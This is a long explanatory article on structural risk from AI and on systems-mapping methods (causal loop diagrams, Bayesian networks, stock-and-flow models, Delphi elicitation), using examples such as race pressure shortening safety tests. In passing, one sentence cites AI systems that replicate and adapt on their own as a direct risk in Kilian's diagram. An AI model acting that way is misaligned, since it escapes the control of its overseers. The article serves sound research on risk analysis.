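# Mapping the structural risks of AI: causal loop diagrams, Bayesian belief networks, stock-and-flow models and the search for leverage points

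## What structural risk from AI is, and why people draw maps of it

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is risk that comes from how AI systems and their social, economic and political surroundings shape each other, beyond any one accident or deliberate misuse. One example is an arms race in which every government would rather go slower. Another is a news environment that people trust less as synthetic text gets cheaper to produce, although no publisher intended this. Harms like these have many contributors and a long history, so they are hard to blame on anyone or describe briefly. Some researchers therefore draw diagrams of them. They ask experts which factors matter, connect the factors with arrows from cause to effect, and look for circular chains of causes and for places where a small intervention might change a lot. This practice is called systems mapping.

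Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the idea of structural risk to the AI debate in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts at the time mostly sorted AI risks into misuse, where someone uses a system to cause harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, to the person who misused the technology or the machine that failed. Policy then concentrates on that step too, with ethical guidelines for engineers, bans on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. Often the chain is much longer and offers more places to intervene.

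Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, which on one prominent reading helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, so neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes their part in the war. For AI, Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed two questions. The first is how AI changes the environment and incentives in which people make decisions (the "structure"). If AI made it possible to locate hidden missile submarines, for example, even a purely defensive state might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, and the war that followed need not involve any AI. The second is how existing incentives affect the way people build and use AI.

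### Competitive pressure and the length of safety tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time its testers got to check new models for dangerous abilities. The report drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says that OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months and the later model o3 for days. Sources told the Financial Times that the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

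Presumably some manager set the schedule. If the company gave that job to a more cautious person, rivals' release dates would stay the same, so the new manager would face the same choice with the same consequences. If the new manager insists on a longer schedule and the company loses customers, those customers go to firms that may have tested less. Naming the manager correctly identifies who set one schedule, but it doesn't explain why schedules are short.

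A clear earlier case of this pattern is the Uber self-driving car that struck and killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They had done so under two pressures that better vision software would not have removed. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

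There is little direct evidence on how strongly competition pushes people towards unsafe choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a simple race in pairs. In each round a player chose safe development, worth one step forward, or unsafe development, worth one and a half steps and a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe moves raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Players took about as many unsafe steps at a maximum risk of 60 percent as at 90, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In a further, exploratory analysis, the best predictor was the rival's last move. In the fullest regression, with the other terms at their baseline, the odds of an unsafe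 move were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had made one. Falling behind was also associated with unsafe play, but that result lost statistical significance when the analysis left out players' first-round choices.

This fits the structural account, in which a player's situation matters more than their character, but the support is weaker than it looks. Every pair raced under the same competitive rules, so the experiment cannot show whether less competition would have made anyone safer. The setback also fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas the worry about AI is that everyone else would suffer it too.

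*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) mathematically models a race in which the labs share the danger. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. The winner takes a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain. Forcing every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety lowers the risk from racing from 75.0 to 53.6 percent, while coordination between the labs lowers it to 4.1 percent. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The safety requirement helps less than coordination because it makes each step less dangerous but leaves a lab with as much to gain from going faster.

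Companies sometimes resist competitive pressure. In November 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, said it had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). A single firm can therefore choose caution, but how far it falls behind depends on its rivals. The essay that announced the delay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), argues largely for legislation that would bind the whole industry. It also describes a "Race to the Top", in which competition improves safety because recruits and customers reward careful companies and others copy them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*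 (2026) argues more generally that competition does not always reduce safety, and that liability, coordination and the value of reliable products can all change the outcome. A causal map with an arrow from competition to shorter testing therefore needs evidence that the link holds in the setting being mapped.

### Kilian's three classes

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, defines structural risks as the dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within a wider sociotechnical system, meaning people, institutions and technology interacting as a whole. In a hospital, for example, the staff, billing rules and diagnostic software each affect how the others work. Kilian uses the structural perspective to classify these risks by what comes before the harm.

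*Antecedent structural causes* are conditions in society that make AI more dangerous. Examples include pressure from a close competitor, which can lead a developer to release a model before testing it thoroughly, and the norms of open-source software, which in Kilian's view can give hostile states access to a powerful model at the same time as everyone else.

*Antecedent AI system causes* begin with the technology, which then affects society. Kilian's main example is the recommendation algorithm on social media, which many people believe has pushed users towards more extreme content and so contributed to political polarisation. He also puts AI's effect on nuclear deterrence in this class.

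*Deleterious feedback loops* are cycles in which each step makes the next one worse. Companies hurry to stay ahead of each other. States, worried about their security, put public money into AI, which speeds the companies up again. Kilian describes a similar cycle between governments. China merged civilian and military research, which deepened American distrust. The United States then restricted exports of advanced chips, and the restrictions accelerated China's efforts to make its own.

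The two antecedent classes correspond to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two questions, and the loops appear when the answers feed into each other. Kilian admits that sorting cases this way is something of a chicken-and-egg problem, because a race that looks like a cause one year is a consequence the next. He places three drivers underneath all three classes: trust, power and incentives. They affect each other at every level from the individual to the globe. For instance, a government that distrusts a rival's restraint may put untested AI into its own defences, which shifts the military balance. These drivers are useful as headings but too broad to be factors in a map, where "trust" would have to become something like public trust in election news, or one general staff's trust in another's promises.

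### What the category excludes

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), Clarke and Whittlestone argue that structure is primarily a perspective and that there is no fixed list of structural risks. Taking this perspective means examining how incentives make even competent, well-meaning people more likely to do harm. One can examine any risk this way, including the Uber crash, which was partly an accident, and a flood of machine-made misinformation, which is partly misuse. Questions such as "what share of AI risk is structural?" therefore have no sensible answer, and one can only ask how important structural causes are for a particular risk. In a later comment, Clarke doubted whether the abstraction was worth keeping. Things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, usually in some mixture, and it is unclear what it would mean for a case to be "mostly" one of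 them.

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues that the "large majority" of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss) is structural, "like climate change". He says "misuse" is the wrong word because almost nobody wants to destroy the world, while "accident" excuses people who should have known better. He expects reckless deployment by people who will accept some danger to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. Rohin Shah replied, in the discussion under Krueger's post, that people do assign blame for accidents, as they did to Boeing for the 737 MAX, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger conceded that this was a good point. It applies to maps too, because a diagram of pressures can obscure the fact that a particular person made a decision, as somebody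 at Uber did in switching off the brake.

If nearly every AI risk has structural causes, the term "structural" is uninformative unless it has a boundary. Kilian's classes do not provide one. He counts the use of an AI system to design a bioweapon, a clear case of misuse, among his antecedent AI system causes. His reason is that AI lowered the barrier, but AI lowers some barrier in almost every case of misuse.

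Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer a better test, which is whether the level of risk would stay basically the same if one agent behaved differently. They assume that it would in many situations, and they compare these to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope explains more than which skier set it off. If one disgruntled insider has sole access to a dangerous system, a change in that person removes most of the danger, so the risk is not structural in this sense. The same is true of a programming error that a company could fix without weakening its competitive position. The test has to apply to the level of risk over many occasions rather than to a single event. One engineer could have prevented the 2018 crash by leaving the brake on, but might not have been able to change how often competing firms make such trade-offs. The risk is more structural when more people stand ready to make the same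 choice.

Structural risk is sometimes confused with "systemic risk", which in the European Union's AI Act refers to the scale of a harm. A structural cause can produce a small harm, such as one car crash, and a lone attacker could conceivably produce a systemic one. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) follows the Act in using the term for large-scale threats to whole societies or economies, and finds 13 categories of them in 86 papers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it for risks that arise from widespread deployment, which it lists separately from misuse and malfunctions, though it warns that the classes overlap.

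These schemes differ in how they treat race pressure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists competition between developers as a risk, alongside others such as environmental harm. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, treat it as an amplifier that makes every other risk more likely and more severe. Anyone making a list has to choose whether to count race pressure as a separate risk or as an amplifier. On a map, it is one factor with arrows to the several things it affects, and it can also have arrows from things that affect it.

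### Causal maps and where the methods come from

A causal map is a drawing in which each factor is a quantity that can rise or fall, such as the weeks a company spends on testing, and each arrow is a claim that one factor affects another. A feedback loop is a chain of arrows that leads back to where it began. For example, pressure from rivals leads a company to shorten its tests and release earlier, which puts pressure on the rivals to shorten theirs. This loop amplifies the initial change. Other loops counteract a change. A serious incident might bring in a regulator who demands longer tests, then relaxes that demand as incidents become rarer.

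People can follow one loop in their heads, but when two or three loops share factors, it is hard to tell even whether a quantity will rise or fall. This is the main practical reason for putting the factors on paper. A drawing also shows which causal links its makers assume, so other people can dispute them one at a time. Kilian expects any measurement of structural risk to be imprecise. He lists causal loop modelling as a possible method but puts more weight on an index of social change and on simulated scenarios.

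All of these methods were first developed for problems other than AI. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system dynamics in the second half of the 1950s. Managers at General Electric had asked him why employment at their appliance factories in Kentucky rose and fell in cycles of several years, because they were not fully convinced that the business cycle explained it. Forrester worked through the company's rules for hiring and inventory and found that they would produce the swings even if orders held steady. Each manager was acting reasonably on the information available, which makes the case a small example of a structural problem. His method grew into *stock-and-flow models*, which track quantities that accumulate, such as inventory or trust, and the rates at which they grow and shrink. The *causal loop diagram*, which shows the arrows and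 loops without the numbers, became popular later as a simpler way to present the same thinking.

The *Bayesian belief network* comes from computer science. Judea Pearl, at the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced the term "Bayesian network" in 1985 and set out the theory in a 1988 book. He wanted to work out how a machine should reason from uncertain evidence when many facts bear on each other. In his networks, each factor depends directly on only a few others, so an expert can state how likely it is given those few, without considering every combination of factors. The arrows showing these dependencies can never form a loop, which makes the method awkward for structural risk from AI, where many of the worries involve feedback loops.

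| Model type | What it shows | Input it needs | Loops allowed? | Probabilities or paths over time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal loop diagram | Which factors push which others up or down, and the loops they form | Judgements about which links exist and their direction | Yes | Neither |
| Stock-and-flow model | How quantities build up and drain away | Starting values, and an equation for each flow | Yes | Paths over time; probabilities only if one repeats the run with varied inputs |
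| Bayesian belief network | How likely each state of a factor is, given its direct causes | A table of probabilities for each factor | No | Probabilities; no paths over time in the basic form |

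## How expert judgement becomes a causal map

Few datasets record how race pressure, public trust and safety testing affect each other, so most arrows on a map of structural risk come from people's judgement. *Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' judgements. CECAN's *Participatory Systems Mapping* (2020), a guide from a research centre at the University of Surrey, divides the work into eleven steps for a group workshop with sticky notes and a large table. The hard parts are deciding what belongs on the map and what to do when the experts disagree.

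### From a question to a list of factors

Organisers first choose a focal question, such as "What determines how many weeks the leading American developers spend testing a model before release?" This specifies the organisations and a quantity, whereas almost any factor would be relevant to "How will AI affect society?" CECAN recommends narrowing the problem to a time and place that participants know. Its example is a map of the bio-based economy around the Humber estuary in northern England, with bio-based energy production as the central factor.

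The question also sets the map's boundary. If the map covers only American developers, Chinese competition can appear only as an outside influence, and the map cannot show a loop in which each country's releases speed up the other's. The period also matters, because the number of skilled testers hardly changes over six months, but companies could train many more over five years.

The next step is to assemble a panel. CECAN advises inviting people who take part in the system or are affected by it, as well as experts with general knowledge. For a map of testing times, the panel might include testers, the managers who set release dates, investors, regulators and business customers. Working alone at first, they each list whatever affects the focal factor or is affected by it. Every entry has to be something that can rise or fall, so "the EU AI Act" would have to become something like "expected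 fine for releasing an undertested model".

The group then merges duplicates so that one cause doesn't look like several, but keeps factors apart if merging them would hide a separate cause. "Race pressure" and "fear of losing customers to a rival" may be two names for one factor. "Investors' impatience" is probably a separate factor, because interest rates can change it even when rivals do nothing. If more than 20 factors remain, CECAN suggests starting with the 20 most important and keeping the others for later.

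### Questions to ask about each arrow

For each pair of factors, the experts say whether one directly affects the other and, if so, which way the arrow points. They then mark the arrow plus if a rise in the cause makes the effect higher than it would otherwise be, and minus if it makes the effect lower. Participants often take "plus" to mean "good", although an arrow from race pressure to accidents would be marked plus. CECAN also warns that people tend to draw more plus arrows than minus ones, and recommends going through the factors again to ask what each might reduce.

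Another common mistake is to draw one influence twice. Suppose race pressure brings the release date forward, and an earlier release date leaves fewer weeks for testing. Someone may add a third arrow directly from race pressure to weeks of testing. That arrow belongs on the map only if pressure also shortens testing in another way, such as by moving testers to product work.

Experts need to be asked separately how strong a causal link is and how confident they are in it. An expert may be almost certain that a small fine has a small effect on testing, but only suspect that a public disaster would have a huge one. A Bayesian belief network uses a table of probabilities instead of a single strength value.

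A map with 20 factors has 380 possible arrows, since each factor could affect any of the 19 others. That is too many for a panel to discuss carefully, so groups usually work outwards from the focal factor. A missing arrow may therefore mean that the experts rejected the link or that nobody thought of it, and good practice is to record which.

### Three ways to combine judgements

In a hypothetical survey, five experts rate the effect of competition on testing time, from −1 (shortens it a lot) to +1 (lengthens it a lot). Three think competition shortens testing, and answer −0.8, −0.8 and −0.6. The other two think competition lengthens testing because business customers punish faulty products, and both answer +0.6.

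**The group agrees on one map.** In a workshop, the five would discuss the arrow until they agreed on a sign and a reason for it. If they could not agree, they might vote, as *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) suggests for one of its examples. Here they would choose a minus arrow by three to two, and the minority's view would be lost unless someone wrote it down. Discussion may help the experts discover why they disagree. Perhaps the three had consumer chatbots in mind and the two were thinking of banks, which inspect what they buy. The group could then improve the map by adding customers' ability to judge safety as a factor. But the most senior or most confident person may end up deciding the sign.

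**Organisers merge individual maps.** Each expert draws a map alone, and the organisers then overlay the maps. This is common with *fuzzy cognitive maps*, whose arrows have numbers for strength. *Participatory modelling for poverty alleviation using fuzzy cognitive maps* combined participants' maps using both a simple average and a weighted average. It calculated each average once with the strengths alone and once with each strength multiplied by the participant's confidence in it.

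For the five experts, the plain average is −0.2, a weak link that none of them believes in. Multiplying strength by confidence also hides the difference between a strong link that an expert doubts (0.9 × 0.2) and a weak link that the expert is sure of (0.2 × 0.9). Both come out at 0.18, although more research might greatly change the first and would probably not change the second. Organisers have to decide what a missing arrow means. If only one of five experts draws an arrow, at 0.8, the merged strength is 0.16 when organisers count the other four as zeros and 0.8 when they leave them out. *Fuzzy cognitive mapping in participatory research and decision making* recommends the technique for combining perspectives into "composite theories", but a composite can be a theory that nobody holds. Anyone who keeps the individual maps can still see how the experts split.

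**Experts revise their answers over Delphi rounds.** In the Delphi method, anonymous experts first answer alone. A facilitator sends them a summary of the answers, often with the reasons people gave, and everyone may then revise. After two or three rounds, the facilitator combines the final answers, usually with equal weights. In the example, the dissenters would see a group median of −0.6. If one of them moved from +0.6 to −0.2, the average would go from −0.2 to −0.36 and the disagreement would look smaller.

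That is progress if the expert moved to correct a mistake, such as misreading "testing time", but not if the expert merely disliked standing alone. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree, but Bolger and Wright, who reviewed research in social psychology in *Improving the Delphi process*, found that some remains. They warn that a panellist's confidence may be taken as a sign of status when it is a poor guide to expertise. Readers can judge what caused the convergence if a study publishes the first and last rounds of answers together, with the experts' reasons.

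The evidence for Delphi comes mainly from simpler tasks than drawing a map. Nicholson, Korb and colleagues (2020), in *BARD*, cite a 1999 review of short-term forecasts and quantity estimates, which found that Delphi generally did better than open discussion or averaging the first-round answers. They describe eliciting causal structure as relatively under-explored, and their own system, BARD, attempts it. Each member of a group builds a Bayesian network privately, then discusses and revises it under a pseudonym. Full Delphi rounds at each of the six stages took far too long, so members move at their own pace and a facilitator assembles the group's network. The facilitator may blend several networks or adopt one person's, which gives that person a great deal of influence over the result. In a study of the tuberculosis risk to Australia, Bayesian Intelligence (2016) automated part of this work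 by using software to combine the experts' networks, and the experts then revised the result.

Whichever method they use, the organisers should show the map to the panel again and also to people who did not help draw it. CECAN treats disagreement at this stage as a sign of where to investigate further, and suggests preserving it by drawing separate maps for different scenarios. For example, the arrow from competition to testing time could be minus on one map and plus on the other. If a proposed policy, such as a minimum testing period, looks useful on both maps, the dispute matters little for that decision. If it looks useful on only one, policymakers need evidence about the arrow before adopting it.

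### Artificial Canaries: milestones from experts, arrows from the authors

Cremer and Whittlestone devised a method for finding "canaries", early warning signs of major advances in AI. Experts list milestones on the way to an advance and draw an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first allows progress on the second. A canary is a milestone that has many outgoing arrows or is a bottleneck on the way to something important.

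They tried the method on "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that matches an average adult on the main cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant work. Cremer had already interviewed 25 experts from computer science, cognitive science, neuroscience and other fields about what held machine learning back. Each limitation became a milestone. This is a sensible way to question experts, because researchers know the faults of the tools they use every day much better than they know how to build a machine that doesn't exist yet.

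The experts did not draw the arrows, however. Cremer and Whittlestone drew them alone and called the map "far from definitive". It gave them three canaries:

- the ability to form abstract, separate representations of things and combine them, which they expected to help with grammar, mathematical reasoning and memory;
- flexible memory, which they expected to allow continual learning;
- the ability to reason about things that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

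These three canaries therefore rest on the causal judgement of two people, and the 25 interviews support only the list of milestones. The number of outgoing arrows also depends on how finely someone divides the milestones. If "continual learning" became three separate abilities, flexible memory would gain two arrows without any change in the world. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that later revisions of this kind could create new canaries.

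Since the map was drawn, AI systems have become fluent in grammar and strong at mathematics, both of which appear on the map after the first canary. It would be hard to check whether the canary came first, because researchers would have to agree on when a system had acquired "disentangled" representations. A map meant for forecasting needs a test for when each milestone has been reached.

Their other example is closer to structural risk, though it remained a thought experiment. To anticipate AI that manipulates voters, organisers would ask people who run online political campaigns which technical limits still hold them back. Specialists in language technology, linguistics and evolutionary biology would then map the milestones that could remove those limits. The resulting map would contain only technical abilities. It would omit platforms' countermeasures and voters' growing suspicion, the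 reactions that could turn a sequence of inventions into a feedback loop.

### Cascading risks: 36 experts and 39 chains

A panel in the United Kingdom's SysRisk project worked on the links as well as the factors. The project mapped threats to health from air pollution, disease and food insecurity, not AI risks. Thirty-six experts, 12 for each topic, worked with 14 members of the project team over seven workshops (Oliver, Doherty and colleagues, 2025, *Appraising cascading systemic risks, ‘watchpoints’, and interventions*).

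To get a varied panel, the team read candidates' research profiles and divided each person's expertise by percentage among six fields: political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental. Nine of the air-quality experts also scored themselves, and the two sets of scores matched poorly. The team had apparently overestimated how much the experts knew about politics. Oliver and colleagues suggest using scores assigned by others to decide whom to approach, and the experts' own scores after that.

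Before the first workshop, each expert sketched three *risk cascades*, chains of events that end in harm to health. The team merged related sketches into themed maps. The experts then corrected the maps and added interventions and *watchpoints*, data sources or monitoring schemes that could show whether a cascade had begun. The project produced 39 cascades and a total of 681 watchpoints and interventions, about 17 per cascade.

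The project had to narrow down its 681 suggestions because no government could act on them all. The experts scored each cascade for likelihood and impact, and the team took the four leading cascades on each topic to a second round of workshops. In a final workshop, the experts judged whether interventions designed for one topic would help or harm the others. They thought 34 of the 49 biosecurity interventions would also benefit food security, but only nine would benefit air quality. Interventions that helped with several risks tended to be vaguer about who would carry them out and who would pay.

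Several of these practices would suit a study of AI. Drafting alone before the first meeting protects unusual ideas, and attaching a data source to a cascade gives people a way to notice when it starts. The experts' check for side effects would also be useful for AI policy, where a measure against misuse might, for example, strengthen the largest companies. However, Oliver and colleagues present the project as a pilot and did not test whether the watchpoints give early warning. They also report the number of suggestions, which shows how productive the workshops were but does not measure the accuracy of the maps.

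A bigger obstacle is that most cascades were straight lines from cause to harm. Oliver and colleagues say the approach largely left out risks that compound each other. A straight line can show competition shortening tests and short tests leading to an accident, but it cannot show the accident changing the competition. Scoring cascades one at a time could also keep a cascade off the shortlist if it looked minor but fed several others. The project team discussed Bayesian belief networks and system dynamics models but judged them better suited to a later step.

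### What a ranking leaves out

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, far more than either mapping study, but did not produce a causal map. It was a Delphi study with rounds in September, October and November 2025. Experts rated 24 risks, including competition between developers as a separate risk. Each person rated only the risks they were familiar with, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's answers and the reasons others had written, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

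For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage within five years. This format preserves some disagreement because an expert can put points at both ends of the scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts differed most over how many points to give catastrophe, and says Delphi "exposes rather than resolves" such differences.

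The five highest-ranked risks were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. Their average severities are almost identical, between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so their order means little. Their average probabilities of catastrophe if current practices continue vary more, from 12.8 percent for false information to 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities.

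A more basic difficulty is that the risks on the list cause each other. The survey defined competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so the definition already includes a causal link. Experts who rated the harm from competition were partly rating the harm from whatever the race releases, which might include the dangerous capabilities and cyberweapons elsewhere on the list. This is one reason not to add up the 24 probabilities, as MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) points out.

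The missing arrows matter most when someone wants to choose a policy. The experts also rated a scenario in which governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. In that scenario, the estimated probability of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points for both competition, to 7 percent, and dangerous capabilities, to 12 percent. Because everything improves at once, the figures cannot show how much of the fall in risk from dangerous capabilities would come from reduced competition. An arrow from competition to dangerous capabilities would put that effect on the map, and estimating the arrow's strength would be a first step towards measuring it.

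Many of the experts evidently had causal links in mind. One wrote that power centralisation creates "self-reinforcing dynamics", and others described feedback between commercial and political power. According to the study, disinformation and the loss of trust in institutions affect each other, although the survey had to treat overlapping risks as separate items. Asking about every link would have been impractical, because there are 552 possible arrows between 24 risks and the experts were already rating two scenarios, seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors of the economy. A follow-up could ask each expert for only the three strongest arrows into and out of one familiar risk, or researchers could use a language model to extract candidate links from the experts' written reasons.

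### Who counts as an expert

Members of the MIT panel needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk or governance. This rule is reasonable for a survey about bioweapons and misaligned AI, but it would exclude most people whose only experience with an AI system is that it made a decision about them.

Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, argue in *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* that such people hold causal knowledge that designers lack. Their main example is an algorithm that American health-care providers used to select patients with complex needs for extra help. Its designers used past spending on health care as a stand-in for need. A causal map of their reasoning would have an arrow to spending from need, but none from access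 to care. Black patients had historically had worse access, so they had spent less than equally sick white patients, and the algorithm tended to miss them.

As a remedy, Martin and colleagues propose *community-based system dynamics*, which goes beyond interviewing the people affected and teaches them to build causal loop diagrams and stock-and-flow models themselves. They can then question the structure of a model as well as supply facts for it. Martin and colleagues think that Black patients with experience of the health system would probably have prevented the error. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and it was researchers studying the algorithm who discovered the bias. Training also takes time, which people with insecure jobs or poor health may not have.

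*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), a small study in the Netherlands, used fewer resources to map a tool that helps municipal caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. The eight participants were municipal staff, members of civil society organisations, and ombudsmen, who mediate between citizens and the city. They identified hazards that the city's public register of algorithms did not reveal, including wrongful refusals that citizens had no effective way to contest.

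Neither welfare claimants nor the tool's developers took part. De Troya and colleagues chose ombudsmen and civil society groups partly because they know about citizens' complaints and have the expertise to pursue them. The study compared the maps with the register, so it does not show how much a panel of engineers would have found. An ombudsman knows what happens to an appeal and a developer knows how the software applies a rule, but neither is an expert on the whole map. Organisers can allow for this by recording which participants had direct experience of the link each arrow represents, and marking the arrow as a guess if nobody did.

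## Causal loop diagrams: what an arrow and a loop assert

Once a panel has settled on its factors and arrows, it can draw them as a causal loop diagram. The diagram has no numbers, so its value depends heavily on whether the signs on its arrows are right and whether readers all read them the same way.

### Signs, loops and delays

The sign of an arrow is its *polarity*. Under the panel's rule, a rise in the cause makes the effect higher (plus) or lower (minus) than it would otherwise be, assuming all other influences on the effect stay the same. A fall in the cause makes the effect lower if the arrow is a plus and higher if it is a minus. If B depends on the present value of A, a plus on the arrow from A to B means ∂B/∂A > 0, and a minus means ∂B/∂A < 0.

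An arrow's sign is harder to check because it assumes that other things stay equal. Suppose race pressure rises in the same year that insurers begin to demand longer tests, and testing time goes up. The minus arrow from race pressure to testing time may still be correct, because the tests might have become even longer without the added pressure. Seeing two quantities rise together therefore isn't enough to determine the sign, which depends on what would have happened otherwise.

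In *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited*, Richardson describes a mistake beginners make when they follow a change around a loop. At a step such as "when testing drops, incidents rise", they write a plus because something rose, but the correct sign is minus. He advises taking each arrow separately and always asking what an *increase* in the cause would do.

A loop with an even number of minus arrows, including zero, is *reinforcing*, and one with an odd number is *balancing*. Diagrams usually label them R and B. Each minus arrow reverses the direction of a change, so a change that travels around a reinforcing loop returns to push the same way as before, while in a balancing loop it returns to push the opposite way. A reinforcing loop can amplify a fall as well as a rise, so the same loop can be a vicious circle at one time and a virtuous circle at another.

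A short line across an arrow marks a *delay*, an effect that takes a long time to appear compared with the others in the diagram. A delay does not change a loop's type, but it can make a balancing loop overshoot. For example, regulators reacting to incidents from two years ago may keep tightening the rules after incidents have begun to fall, and keep relaxing them after incidents have begun to rise again.

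### An illustration: testing under competition

The diagram below is an invented example with two competing developers, shown from the point of view of one of them. "Race pressure" is the share of customers that developer's managers expect to lose by releasing a month late. "Time spent testing" is measured in weeks per model, "incidents" is the number of serious failures per year, and "regulation" is the minimum number of weeks of testing the law requires of both developers.

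| Arrow | Sign | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's capability → race pressure | + | A stronger rival wins more customers from a late release |
| Race pressure → time spent testing | − | Managers cut testing to release sooner |
| Time spent testing → incidents | − | Testers find faults before customers do |
| Incidents → regulation | +, delayed | Legislators respond to failures, but slowly |
| Regulation → race pressure | − | If neither firm may skip tests, each has less to fear from a hasty rival |
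| Regulation → time spent testing | + | The law requires more weeks |
| Time spent testing → rival's capability | − | Shorter tests mean an earlier release, and the rival spends more to catch up |

These seven arrows form three loops. In the first, race pressure shortens tests, short tests cause incidents, incidents lead to regulation, and regulation relieves race pressure. This loop has three minus arrows, so it is balancing. A shorter balancing loop has one minus arrow: regulation lengthens tests, longer tests prevent incidents, and fewer incidents weaken the case for regulation. The reinforcing loop has two minus arrows: race pressure shortens tests, the early release prompts the rival to build up its capability, and the stronger rival adds to the pressure. Without the last row of the table, the rival's capability would be an outside influence and the diagram would have no reinforcing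 loop.

One disputed sign can change a loop's type. Suppose the law binds only the home company. A stricter law then gives the foreign rival an advantage, and the arrow from regulation to race pressure changes from minus to plus. The longest loop now has two minus arrows, which makes it reinforcing. Incidents lead to a stricter law, the law adds to race pressure, and managers cut testing that the law doesn't require, which leads to more incidents.

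The arrow from incidents to regulation is also open to dispute. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reproduces a map of feedback loops in AI regulation (Losi, 2023) to show that ineffective regulation may reduce support for new regulation. In the race example, an incident that happens despite a new law could favour more regulation by alarming the public, or less by convincing people that such laws don't work. A single arrow can show only one of these effects. Adding "confidence that regulation works" as a factor shows both, and also creates a new reinforcing loop in which a weak law permits incidents, incidents lower confidence, and low confidence keeps the law weak.

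Koessler and Schuett recommend causal mapping to AI companies and think it may be particularly helpful for analyzing competitive dynamics. They suggest, for example, that a company could map the effects of external audits before deciding whether to announce them. The general technique they describe connects events, such as missed deadlines. A group would have to restate these events as quantities before putting signs on the arrows.

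### Kilian's two loops

Kilian published a causal loop diagram that connects structural drivers with accidents and misuse. The caption explains two of its arrows. The arrow from race dynamics to conflict has a plus sign because race dynamics increase the chance of conflict, and the arrow from disinformation to trust in the information environment has a minus sign because disinformation decreases that trust. The caption also identifies two reinforcing loops, one for the information ecosystem and one for power asymmetry. Dashed lines show examples of more direct risks, such as AI systems that replicate and adapt on their own.

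Kilian describes how the information loop could close. When people distrust the information environment and powerful tools are easy to obtain, bad actors may spread more disinformation, which lowers trust further. This implies a second minus arrow, from trust back to disinformation, and two minus arrows make the loop reinforcing, which matches the caption. In a wider version, governments respond to the loss of trust with AI-generated counter-narratives, which Kilian expects to degrade the information environment still more. That step is easier to dispute, because if a government's messages were accurate and people believed them, they would restore trust and the loop through government would be balancing.

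The caption gives the power loop's name and type but doesn't list its arrows. In the closest account in the text, leaders put AI into defence networks because they want power and control. This can shift the balance between attack and defence, and other states then adopt more AI to keep up. Every link in that account is a plus. Kilian calls the process a virtuous circle in the best of times that can turn vicious in a crisis, which fits a reinforcing loop.

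The caption names no balancing loop, although the text contains candidates. Regulators, ethics boards and legislatures exist partly to restrain hasty deployment. Kilian thinks they often lack technical capacity and respond slowly compared with the pace of AI development. A delay mark could show the slowness, but a plus or minus sign cannot show that an arrow is weak. A mapmaker who leaves out weak balancing loops for that reason will end up with a diagram in which every loop is reinforcing.

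### Gradual disempowerment as a set of loops

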